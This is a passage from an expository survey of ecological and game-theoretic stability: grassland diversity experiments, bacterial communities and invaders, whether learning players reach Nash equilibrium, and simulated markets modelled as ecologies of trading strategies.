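An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing the communities in advance and following all of them. In 1994, ecologists sowed 168 plots in a Minnesota field, each nine metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species drawn at random from a list of 18 perennials. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) covers the results from 1996 to 2005. Every August, the researchers clipped strips of each plot, then dried and weighed the plants. Growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold over the decade, so the plots faced plenty of disturbance.

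Stability here is the average plant mass over the years divided by its standard deviation. A plot that averages 300 grams and typically strays from that by 100 has a stability of 3. By this measure, total plant mass was about 70% more stable in plots with 16 species than in plots with one, but individual species were less stable in plots with more species.

Both can be true because of how fluctuations add up. In these plots, the variance of a species' mass grew roughly as its average mass to the power 1.6. Suppose that n species share a total mass M equally and fluctuate independently. Each then has a variance of c(M/n)^1.6, where c is a constant, and the variance of the total is

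n × c(M/n)^1.6 = cM^1.6 / n^0.6

With 16 species, the standard deviation of the total is 2.3 times smaller than with one species of the same total mass, so the total is 2.3 times as stable. Each species has a sixteenth of the mass but about a ninth of the standard deviation, so it is 43% less stable. The measured gain in the total's stability was smaller than calculated, presumably because a few species dominated most plots and all the species had the same weather. Plots with 16 species also held 180% more plant mass than plots with one, which steadied the total further because the standard deviation grows more slowly than the mass.

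Nothing in the calculation requires the species to respond to one another, so a steady total may reflect only averaging, not rivals keeping each other in check. When one species declines and others grow to fill the gap, ecologists call it compensation. Tilman and colleagues found no sign that compensation increased with diversity. *Biodiversity stabilizes plant communities through statistical-averaging effects rather than compensatory dynamics* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) separated averaging from compensation at nine natural grassland sites and in two experiments, one of them the Minnesota plots with data up to 2018. Compensation did make communities steadier, but diverse communities did not have consistently more of it, and the benefit of diversity came mainly from averaging. In the second experiment, less stable species offset the averaging, and diversity brought no clear benefit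 overall.

Averaging also depends on the species not rising and falling together. If all 16 in the example did, the total would be as unstable as each species, and less stable than a single species with the same total mass.

Diversity can stabilize single species as well as whole communities. *Diversity Promotes Temporal Stability across Levels of Ecosystem Organization in Experimental Grasslands*, which tracked 42 variables in another set of plots, found both effects. The full benefit to the community total may take years to appear. Tilman and colleagues found a stronger effect in the second half of their decade-long study, and *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* (Wagg, Roscher and colleagues, 2022) reports the same trend.

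The grassland results are compatible with those from food webs because the grassland studies measure total biomass, while the food-web studies use an eigenvalue that describes the slowest recovery anywhere in the community. Total biomass can stay constant even while individual species are still recovering, since a rise of 10 grams in one species cancels a fall of 10 grams in another. The total is therefore useful to someone who needs hay, but not to someone who needs a particular plant.

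The researchers also weeded the plots three or four times a year, which kept out new species. The experiment therefore shows how diversity affects a community when people maintain its membership, but not which species the community would have ended up with on its own.

### Bacteria with two dials

With bacteria, researchers can vary the number of species and the strength of their interactions separately, and watch many generations in days. Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and colleagues did this in an experiment published in *Science* in 2022. According to MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?*, they assembled communities of 2 to 48 species and strengthened the interactions by adding food. More food lets populations grow larger, and larger populations change their surroundings more, for example by making them acidic.

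With few species and weak interactions, every species survived and the populations were steady. Raising either the number of species or the strength of interactions led to partial coexistence, in which some species died out and the rest stabilized. Raising them further produced lasting fluctuations. The theory of random communities predicts this order. Daniel Rodriguez Amor, one of the researchers, told the University of Graz that the changes were abrupt once a community crossed a threshold.

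In a follow-up, *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025), Hu, Barbier and colleagues studied the same kind of system, using species from a library of 80 bacteria collected from soil, leaves and the Charles River. The medium for weak interactions contained 1 gram each of yeast extract and soytone per litre. For strong interactions, they added 5 grams of glucose and 4 of urea. Each day they diluted every community thirtyfold in fresh medium and added a trace of all its original species to imitate migration.

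They started 17 communities with 20 species each in the rich medium. Nine settled and eight kept fluctuating. Only two to nine species survived in each community. About twice as many survived in the fluctuating communities as in the settled ones, much as Roy and colleagues found in their simulations. In the poor medium, all the communities settled.

In the rich medium, all 17 communities started with the same number of species and the same food, yet about half settled and half did not. From species number and average interaction strength, the researchers could predict which outcomes were likely, but not which one a particular community would reach.

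In these experiments, researchers could count failures from the beginning, which was not possible in the food-web survey. Their main weakness is that they were short. The follow-up ran for 12 days, or about 60 generations at five doublings a day, and the researchers classed a community as fluctuating if its density still varied by more than a set amount between days 4 and 6. Over so short a time, a very slow approach to equilibrium could look like lasting fluctuation. Rodriguez Amor also says more research is needed to establish how far the results apply outside the laboratory.

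### What makes the bacteria fluctuate

Adding food changes several things at once, and researchers in 2025 and 2026 have questioned which of them matters. In *Resource supply dynamics control stability and chaos in complex ecosystems*, Rowland-Chandler, Goyal and Shou (2026) modelled consumers that compete for resources. In some versions of the model the resources reproduce, as prey do, and in others they flow in from outside at a constant rate, as nutrients do in some laboratory cultures.

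Stability in their model depends on ρ, the correlation between how heavily a consumer depletes a resource and how much it grows by doing so. If the resources are otherwise alike, the community is stable when

- ρ² > S*/M*, for resources that reproduce
- ρ² > S*/M, for resources supplied from outside

S* is the number of surviving consumers, M the number of resources at the start, and M* the number of resources that survive. Suppose 40 consumers survive on 100 initial resources. With outside supply, ρ has to exceed 0.63 for the community to be stable. If the resources reproduce instead and half of them have died out, ρ has to exceed 0.89. A resource that keeps flowing in cannot go extinct, and when it is scarce, its level depends more on the inflow than on small changes in consumption. Outside supply also removes the chaos. When communities with outside supply did become unstable, they almost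 always went straight to unlimited growth.

Hu's bacteria fluctuated even though their food came from outside. Rowland-Chandler and colleagues therefore suspect a cause other than competition for food, such as changes in acidity, direct interactions between species, or feeding once a day instead of continuously.

The timing of nutrient supply alone can determine whether a community settles or fluctuates irregularly, even when it has only two members. Behringer, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations*, grew two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* together for 90 days, one that makes more of the nutrient methionine than it needs and one that cannot make any. When the researchers moved the cultures to fresh medium every two days, the populations settled at about 99% producers and 1% dependants. When they moved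 them every ten days, the proportions swung irregularly.

The producers use up the glucose first. Over the following days many of them die, and the dependants live on the methionine, waste and dead cells the producers leave behind. Some of this material carries over into the next round and changes how it starts, so each round differs from the one before. In a model fitted to the data, a ten-day interval produced chaos, while the same strains left undisturbed would settle. The evidence for chaos depends on that model, because 90 days contain only nine ten-day rounds, too few to show chaos on their own. The model also predicts that the dependants die out at two-day intervals, but in the experiment they survived.

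Lasting fluctuations therefore do not require many species. The same group of species can stabilize or fluctuate depending on when its members respond, as with the trading agents that all acted on the same price.

### One newcomer

Local stability concerns small changes in the species already present. It gives no protection against a species that was not there before. Take two competitors, each of which would settle at a population of 1 by itself, and let each individual limit the other species half as much as its own. They settle at 0.67 each and return there after a disturbance. Now add a third species that is also limited half as much by each resident, but limits both of them twice as much as they limit themselves. Its initial growth rate is

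1 − 0.5 × 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33

The newcomer's initial growth rate is positive, so it spreads. Its population settles at 1, where each resident's growth rate is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, so both residents die out. No one could have predicted this by studying only the two residents, however long they had been in balance.

Lake Victoria had roughly 500 species of cichlids, small fish that had evolved there over thousands of years. In the 1950s and early 1960s, people released the Nile perch, a predator that can weigh well over 100 kilograms, to improve the fishing. Its numbers stayed low for about two decades and then exploded. Biologists estimate that around 200 of the cichlid species disappeared. Heavy fishing also contributed, as did pollution, which clouded the water and used up its oxygen. Yet the total weight of fish caught rose several-fold, so someone judging the lake by its catch alone would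 have concluded that it was doing better than ever.

Guam is a clearer case. The brown tree snake reached the island soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The island's birds had evolved without such a predator, and by the late 1980s ten of the twelve native forest bird species had vanished from its forests. Birds disappeared across the island as the snake spread, while nearby islands without the snake kept most of their forest birds.

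These cases are famous because they were disasters, so they show how much damage one new arrival can do but not how often that happens. Most new arrivals leave no trace, and nobody records them. Hu and colleagues could count failures as well as successes because they added the newcomers themselves. In the rich medium, where interactions were strong, newcomers established themselves in 8 of 61 attempts on fluctuating communities and 1 of 60 on settled ones. In the poor medium, they succeeded 56% of the time, and 85% when the community had started with 12 species instead of 20.

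The best predictor of a newcomer's chances was the share of the original species that had survived. When interactions were weak, a newcomer did about as well as an original member had. When interactions were strong, it did worse, which suggests that early arrivals had an advantage and that arrival order helped determine which community formed. Rios Garza, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community*, likewise found that one set of gut bacteria can settle into different states.

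Strong interactions kept most newcomers out but made the successful ones more disruptive. Hu and colleagues compared invaded communities with copies that had received no newcomer. The two differed in 53% of their species when interactions were strong and 39% when they were weak. Total mass changed by an average factor of 2.9 under strong interactions and 1.15 under weak ones. A community that has resisted dozens of newcomers may therefore change the most when one gets in.

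## Whether learning players reach equilibrium: results from game theory

Unlike a bacterium, a trading program or an AI agent can change its strategy when it is doing badly, so learning might stabilize a population that would otherwise keep fluctuating. Game theorists test this by modelling agents as players who repeat the same game and adjust their strategies as they play.

In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) explains that the proof applies a fixed-point theorem. Such a theorem implies that if you drop a map of a city on the ground in that city, some point on the map lies exactly above the place it represents, but it doesn't show how to find that point. Nobody has found a way of learning that reaches equilibrium in every game, according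 to *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023), although economists often assume that players will get there eventually.

### Matching pennies

Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins a point from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins a point from Alice if they differ. If Alice favours heads, Bob gains by showing tails, and then Alice gains by showing tails too. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player chooses at random and shows heads half the time. (In a pure equilibrium, each player sticks to one action.)

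Let x be the amount by which Alice's probability of heads exceeds one half, and y the same for Bob. Alice's expected gain per round is then 4xy and Bob's is −4xy. Suppose that each player keeps nudging its own probability in whichever direction raises its payoff, a method called gradient ascent. With a step size of η, the updates are

x_new = x + ηy

y_new = y − ηx

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the cross terms cancel:

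x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and doubles in about 139 steps. If Alice starts at 60% heads and Bob at 50%, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, a little further out each time. Around step 330, one of them is showing the same side in every round. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so from then on the players circle along the boundary set by those limits.

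Smaller steps only delay this. With η = 0.01, the distance takes about 22 laps to double instead of 2.2. Taking turns helps more. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that if the second player sees the first one's new strategy before moving, the distance stays bounded but doesn't shrink to zero, so the players keep circling instead of spiraling outward. For the price-correcting agents in the first section, by contrast, taking turns removed the problem altogether.

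None of this shows in the players' average behaviour. Over many laps, each player shows heads about half the time and wins about as often as it loses, exactly as at equilibrium. But an opponent who met Alice while she was playing nearly all heads could beat her easily. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves more generally that, in games with two players and two actions, average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium if the steps shrink over time, whether or not the strategies settle.

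Other common learning rules fail in the same game or similar ones. Under multiplicative weights, a player multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's payoff. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how, in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this rule drives players towards extreme strategies and then keeps them fluctuating there.

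A small change to the learning rule lets the players reach equilibrium in matching pennies. Both players take a trial step, see which adjustment would improve their payoff from there, then go back and make that adjustment instead. Each step multiplies their distance from equilibrium by √(1 − η² + η⁴), so at η = 0.1 the distance halves in about 139 steps. This is the extra-gradient method. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists it among several methods that provably reach equilibrium in zero-sum games. Since the game and the players' motives haven't changed, whether they settle here depends on how they learn.

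### Games in which learning settles

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley identified a class of games, called potential games, in which self-interest is enough to bring players to equilibrium. In a potential game, whenever a single player switches action, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in a quantity that is the same for all players. Every switch that improves a player's own payoff therefore raises this quantity. Because there are only finitely many combinations of actions, the quantity cannot rise forever, so players who improve one at a time must stop at a pure Nash equilibrium.

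Traffic is the standard example. Suppose ten drivers choose between two roads, and each road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Eight start on road A and two on road B. The first driver to switch from A to B cuts their trip from 8 minutes to 3, the second from 7 to 4, and the third from 6 to 5. Each road then has five drivers, and nobody gains by switching.

That works because the drivers move one at a time. If all ten react at once to the original split, the eight on A switch and everyone ends up on B. In the next round everyone switches back, and the drivers never settle. Each trip now takes 10 minutes instead of 5. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) finds, however, that in potential games with randomly chosen payoffs and many actions, three or more players who all switch to their best reply at once are likely to reach equilibrium.

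Equilibrium is harder to reach in large populations. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) studies traffic-like games with very large populations and proves that standard learning rules, including gradient methods, produce chaos and severe inefficiency. The older convergence proofs avoid this by dividing each learning step by the greatest possible congestion, which makes players almost unresponsive to actual delays as the population grows. Scaling down the steps in the same way would have steadied the seven trading agents.

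The equilibrium that players reach in a potential game can be bad for all of them. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game. In one version, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so selfish learning reliably leads both to defect and earn 1. The opposite problem arises when sellers learn to cooperate at their customers' expense, as some pricing programs do when they converge on high prices.

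A different approach works in every finite game, but its guarantee is weaker. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000) proposes a rule based on regret, which measures how much more a player would have earned if it had played another action every time it played a given one. Suppose a player has chosen action A in 60 of 100 rounds and would have earned 30 more points in total by choosing B in those 60. Its average regret is 0.3 points per round. If it has just played A, it switches to B with a probability proportional to that regret, say 10%, and otherwise plays A again. The player needs to know the history of play and its own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs.

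If everyone follows this rule, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Suppose a referee draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part. The referee's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Traffic lights play the referee's role at a crossroads, where a driver who sees green does best to go because the other driver sees red and stops. Players using the regret rule have no referee, but the history they have all seen can coordinate them in much the same way.

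The convergence applies to the record of play, meaning the share of past rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that even this record need not approach a single point. Milionis and colleagues cite results showing that the underlying play can diverge, cycle or be chaotic even when guarantees about averages hold. For example, a supplier that alternates between 0 and 200 units of electricity a day delivers 100 on average, but a customer who needs 100 every day gets nothing on half of them.

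Many learning algorithms also meet only a weaker standard, under which the player does no worse than if it had played its best single action in every round. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* constructs algorithms that meet this standard but end up playing only combinations that include strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Hart and Mas-Colell's version of regret rules that out, because a player that keeps choosing a dominated action would keep accumulating regret for that particular action.

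### What no learning rule can guarantee

In matching pennies, Alice responds to Bob's strategy and her own payoffs, but not to Bob's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell call such learning uncoupled. It suits most competitive settings, because a firm can often see what its rivals do but rarely knows what they earn. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they proved that no uncoupled rule can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that adjust strategies smoothly and without randomness, based only on current strategies. It does not assume that the players are rational, or even that they try to improve.

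In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, three players sit in a circle. Each shows heads or tails and earns 1 if their choice differs from the next player's. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose that player 1 drifts to 51% while the others stay at 50%. A rule that always finds equilibrium should bring player 1 back to 50%. Now suppose a second game is identical except that player 3 earns 1.04 instead of 1 for showing heads when player 1 shows tails. The equilibrium of that game is 51%, 50% and 50%, so the rule must leave everyone where they are. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust player 1's play in the same way in both. Player 1 therefore stays at 51% in the original game as well.

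The same argument applies to all three players, so none of them corrects its own drift, and every diagonal entry in the system's community matrix is zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Here that sum is zero, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts, and the equilibrium is unstable.

There are several ways around the theorem. In zero-sum and potential games, a player can infer something about the other players' payoffs from its own, and some uncoupled rules converge. Randomness also helps. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can always reach a pure equilibrium if the game has one. Under one such rule, each player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and it was already playing a best reply, and otherwise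 chooses at random. This is essentially a blind search, so it can be slow. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 possible combinations, and if only one is an equilibrium, hitting it twice in a row takes around a million rounds.

Players can also do better by anticipating how the others' strategies will change. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes learners that use extra internal variables to do this and can reach the equilibrium in the three-player game. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) examines players who favour better actions without committing fully to the best one. Near an equilibrium that meets a condition called uniform stability, these players settle close to it if they learn slowly enough, and settling closer requires slower learning. If an equilibrium fails the condition, some of these players'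 learning rules are unstable at any speed.

Milionis and colleagues proved that, even when players know everyone's payoffs, no learning rule can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game if the rule is continuous, uses no randomness and stays at any equilibrium once it reaches it. Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. They count a rule as convergent only if some measure of how far play is from the equilibria falls steadily along every path. Such a measure would allow the whole space of strategies, which has no hole, to shrink continuously into a thin ring around the loop. This is topologically impossible, for the same reason that you can't shrink a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it.

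The result is narrow, since almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes that a very simple rule, "pick one equilibrium and go straight to it", reaches equilibrium in every game from every starting point. The rule passes the stricter test in ordinary games but fails it in the loop game, because a slight nudge away from some other equilibrium sends the players on a long trip to the chosen one. But taking even one step is as hard as computing the equilibrium, and no fast general method for that exists unless two classes of problems, P and PPAD, are the same. Settling for near-equilibria does not always help. Milionis and colleagues found games in which no rule of the type they studied converges even to strategies from which a player could gain up to about 9% of the payoff range by switching.

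The impossibility theorem about uncoupled learning is more relevant to competing programs than the other one, because it applies to an entire neighbourhood of ordinary games and assumes that players don't know each other's payoffs, which is usually true of competitors.

### Games drawn at random

Impossibility theorems show that a learning rule will fail to reach equilibrium in some games, but not how common those games are. To find out what is typical, several researchers drew the payoffs of games at random, as May had done with the interactions between species in ecosystems.

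*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies games between two players with 50 actions each. Both learn by experience-weighted attraction, a rule that experimental economists have found to match human learning in simple games reasonably well. Each player keeps a score for every action. After each step, the player multiplies each old score by 1 − α and adds what the action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. It then plays each action with probability proportional to e^(β × score). A high α means the player forgets quickly, and a high β means it strongly favours actions with high scores.

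Forgetting adds the self-damping that matching pennies lacked. Near the equilibrium of that game, this rule multiplies the players' distance from equilibrium by √((1 − α)² + β²) at each step. If β is 0.1, forgetting slightly more than 0.5% of the past per step is enough to make the players spiral inward instead of outward.

Galla and Farmer held β at 0.01 and varied α and Γ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated. Play settled when Γ was close to −1 and memories were short. It followed cycles or chaotic paths over a large region where memories were long, especially when Γ was near 0. In an extreme case, the probability of an action fell to 10⁻⁷² before the action became common again. Payoffs alternated between quiet periods and sudden bursts, much like volatility in financial markets and in simulated markets whose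 traders switch strategies.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. Their simulations went only up to five, because ten players with ten actions each would need 100 billion random payoffs, so for larger numbers they relied on a formula that assumes very many actions. When payoffs are unrelated, play settles at a single resting point only if

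β√(e(p − 1)) < α

where e is about 2.718. This has the same form as May's criterion, σ√(SC) < d. The intensity of choice β takes the place of interaction strength, forgetting takes the place of self-damping, and the number of opponents takes the place of the number of links.

The table shows the smallest ratio of α to β at which play can settle. The last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how much a player still favors some actions over others at that ratio. It gives the standard deviation of the action probabilities as a percentage of their average, which would be 0% for a player equally likely to choose every action.

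| Players | Smallest α/β that settles | Spread of a player's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 131% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 81% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 10% |

A hundred players can therefore settle, but only by choosing among their actions almost at random. The stable state they reach is not a Nash equilibrium in any useful sense, because nearly every player could earn more by switching to its best action.

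Sanders and colleagues found that when payoffs are negatively correlated, the chaotic region grows with the number of players until it dominates. Even in zero-sum games, where two players settle if they forget at all, play among three or more can be chaotic over a range of α. When payoffs are positively correlated and memories are long, play usually settles, but at one of many resting points, depending on where it started.

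These games all have many actions. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) studies games with many players who have only two actions each. It finds that learning fails there too and leaves the players with worse outcomes than they could have had. It identifies the degree of competition and the speed of forgetting as the main factors that determine stability across the models studied so far.

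Those results all depend on one family of learning rules. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, looked for a feature of the game that would predict failure to reach equilibrium under many rules. They let two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. Play then either reaches a pure equilibrium or enters an endless cycle, as in matching pennies.

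Cycles become common as games get larger. With two actions per player and unrelated payoffs, the counting formula gives a cycle in one of every eight games. With 30 actions per player, 84% of games have at least one cycle, including 36% that have no pure equilibrium and 48% that also have one. Cycles are even more common when players compete, so that one's gain tends to be the other's loss. With ten actions per player and a payoff correlation of −0.7, 97.3% of games have at least one cycle.

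To test whether cycles matter for more realistic learners, Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 games with 20 actions and ran six learning rules on each from 100 starting points. The rules ranged from simple reinforcement, which repeats whatever has worked, to a forward-looking rule that predicts the opponent's next adjustment and responds to it. For every rule, the relative size of a game's cycles explained more than 75% of the variation in how often learning failed to converge. Cycle size predicts convergence less reliably for a single game than for groups of games. In some games without cycles, the learners still failed to converge, and in some games with no pure equilibrium, they reached a mixed one.

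Whether players reach equilibrium can depend on the order in which they move and the rule they use to choose their moves. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, proved that when players give best replies in a fixed rotation, the share of games in which they reach a pure equilibrium shrinks toward zero as the games get larger. If a random player moves each time, they reach one in almost all the large games that have one. A fixed rotation can trap players in a loop that a random order would eventually break. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a class of random games in which players find a pure equilibrium if they accept any improvement, but not if they insist on the best reply.

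### Whether real games are special

People design auctions, exchanges and road networks, so the games that agents play in them are not random draws and may mostly belong to the small share in which learning reaches equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues reply that it would be circular to assume that these games must be special because they are stable, since no one has established that competing firms or traders play at equilibrium. They contrast this with ecology, where researchers faced the same question about May's random communities but knew that many real ecosystems had lasted.

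The objection is still partly right. Traffic is close to a potential game, and games whose payoffs are close to those of a potential game tend to behave like one. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses this closeness, which it calls potentialness, to study when learning converges. A designer who can choose a market's rules could try to make the market close to a potential game. But the chaotic traffic games described above are also potential games, so being a potential game does not prevent chaos if a large population reacts too strongly.

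Data on how people learn would be a more direct test. Galla and Farmer compared their model with published laboratory experiments and concluded that people's memory and intensity of choice may put them in or near the chaotic region. Most of those experiments used games with only a few actions, so they show only that the way people learn could produce chaos in a complicated game. The simulations also keep payoffs fixed for thousands of rounds. In a real market, new products and competitors keep changing the payoffs, so even players whose learning would converge may not have time to do so.

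## Simulated markets treated as ecologies

The games in the previous section have fixed payoffs, but what a trading strategy earns depends on how much money already follows it. If only one trader notices that a share is underpriced, that trader can buy it at the low price. If a thousand traders notice, their purchases raise the price and leave little profit for any of them. Some researchers therefore simulate markets as ecologies of strategies, which lets them test Friedman's claim that traders who destabilize prices lose money and are driven out of the market.

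### Strategies as species

*Market force, ecology, and evolution* (Farmer, 2002) sets out the analogy in detail, comparing a trading strategy to a species and the money invested in it to the species' population. Selection occurs as money moves from losing strategies to profitable ones. Speculators are the animals, which feed on mispricing. The plants are people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as raising cash or reducing a risk, and who bring in money from outside. Farmer describes strategies in general as "evolving automata", and Farmer's own firm, Prediction Company, left every trading decision to computer programs.

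Farmer lists limits to the analogy. Nothing in biology corresponds to a price that everyone sees almost at once. People can also design new strategies or combine any two existing ones, whereas species evolve by random variation and rarely interbreed.

In Farmer's model, buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, by an amount that depends on liquidity, the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price much. Suppose a share will predictably rise by 2% tomorrow, and each million traded moves its price by 0.1%. A trader who buys 10 million today raises today's price by 1%, and selling tomorrow cuts tomorrow's rise from 2% to 1%. The trade earns 1% of 10 million, or 100,000, the most a single trader can make. Buying 20 million would earn nothing, because the whole rise would happen a day early. A lone trader who maximizes profit therefore removes only half of the pricing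 error.

Competition removes more of the predictable rise. If nine traders know about it and each chooses the best amount given what the others do, each buys 2 million and the rise shrinks to 0.2%. Each earns 4,000, although they could have earned about 11,000 each by agreeing to buy only 10 million between them. Friedman's mechanism works at its best here, because the traders' failure to cooperate corrects the price.

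Farmer concludes that markets take years to decades to become efficient, meaning that nobody can make unusual profits from information that is already available. Professionals consider a strategy good if its average yearly return is as large as the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Farmer calculates that even a strategy this good needs four years of results before an investor can be reasonably confident that it was not just lucky. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests all its profits then needs about 30 years to grow from a million to a billion.

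### Three strategies in one market

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market with one stock, one bond and three strategies:

- Value investors estimate the stock's fundamental value from its past dividends, and hold more of it the further its price is below that estimate.
- Trend followers buy after the price has risen and sell after it has fallen.
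- Noise traders trade mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap. They represent people who don't follow the market closely.

Each step of the simulation is roughly one trading day. Every strategy's demand for the stock depends on its wealth, its signal and the price, so the computer looks for the price at which total demand equals the fixed number of shares. That price determines how much each strategy gained or lost, and its wealth changes accordingly:

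Wᵢ(t + 1) = (1 + fπᵢ(t)) Wᵢ(t)

Here Wᵢ is the wealth of strategy i, πᵢ is its return, and f is the reinvestment rate. If f is 1, each strategy keeps its gains and bears its losses. If f is above 1, outside investors also add money to winners and withdraw it from losers.

The researchers first held each strategy's wealth constant and measured its average return under many divisions of the total. Returns depended strongly on how much money already followed each strategy, an effect called density dependence. When noise traders held 42% of all wealth, the returns of value investors and trend followers each fell steadily as that strategy's share grew. More money in trend following made everyone's returns more volatile, and prices became unstable when trend followers held most of the wealth.

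*Market Ecology, Pareto Wealth Distribution and Leptokurtic Returns in Microscopic Simulation* describes a cycle that density dependence can produce in another simulated market. A strategy happens to win, its followers become rich, and their orders grow large enough to move prices against them. They lose their money, another strategy takes over, and the cycle repeats.

In Scholl and colleagues' market, such cycles can end. Once traders could reinvest, the average path from most starting points led to a single equilibrium, at which noise traders held 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. All three then earned 2.05% a year, almost the same as the 2% from holding the stock.

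The researchers also estimated the community matrix near this equilibrium. The table restates it as the change in each strategy's yearly return, in percentage points, when the strategy at the top of the column gains one percentage point of total wealth.

| Return of | Noise traders grow | Value investors grow | Trend followers grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
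| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Each strategy lowers its own return when it grows and raises the returns of the other two. At the efficient point no strategy has an advantage, so one that grows beyond its share creates a mispricing that the other two can exploit. Mutual benefit was a destabilizing positive feedback in May's ecosystems, but in this market it helps restore the balance, because a strategy that grows too large earns less than its rivals and its share of the wealth shrinks again.

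These relationships change with the division of wealth, so observing how two strategies affect each other at one division does not establish how they will at another. When value investors held 55% of the wealth and trend followers 19%, growth in trend following lowered the returns of value investors, while growth in value investing still raised the returns of trend followers, so trend followers had become predators of value investors. Farmer's earlier equations had treated such relationships as fixed, which Scholl and colleagues found to be a poor approximation.

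### Why the market stays away from its equilibrium

Individual paths vary widely around the average path. According to the table, trend followers earn about one percentage point less a year when they hold 28% of the wealth instead of 23%. But their yearly returns typically differ from the average by 4.6 points, so luck moves far more money from year to year than skill does, and an investor would need about 90 years of results to be reasonably sure that the shortfall was real.

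Scholl and colleagues give a similar example using the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The annual ratio is roughly 0.5 for the American stock market as a whole. Confirming that a strategy achieves 0.6 rather than 0.5 takes 400 years of returns, or (2/0.1)². In their simulation, the division of wealth was still often more than 20% away from equilibrium after 200 years.

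The market approached its long-run pattern at about the same speed whether the reinvestment rate f was 0.1 or 3, presumably because faster reinvestment moves money to lucky strategies as quickly as to good ones. Changing the amount of noise had a much larger effect.

The wandering affects prices. In one 200-year simulation that began at the equilibrium, volatility was usually low, with occasional violent bursts. The wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in how far the price was from fundamental value. Volatility was highest when value investors suddenly lost much of their wealth while trend followers were still rich.

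This market tends toward a good equilibrium from most starting points, but it still spends long periods away from it. The 200-year histories are limited evidence of persistence because they come only from markets in which all three strategies survived. A simulation stopped as soon as any strategy became insolvent. New strategies could not enter, and Scholl and colleagues leave open whether they would make the market more or less stable.

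### Too many agents with the same idea

Trend followers can destabilize prices by buying what is already rising, but crowding can destabilize prices even without them. Physicists study crowding with the minority game, which *Physics and Complexity* (2012) describes as a simple model of some features of a stock market. In each round, an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, such as buying or selling, and those on the less popular side win. This rule reflects the idea that a buyer gets a better price when most others are selling.

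Each agent knows which side won in the last m rounds, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every history. At the start, each agent receives a few strategies at random. It scores each strategy by how well it would have done and always plays the one with the highest score.

If 101 agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the number of buyers would typically differ from its average by about 5. If 30 of them instead shared a strategy and moved together, the typical difference would rise to about 16. If another 30 used exactly the opposite strategy, the two groups would cancel out and the difference would fall to about 3, less than if all 101 tossed coins.

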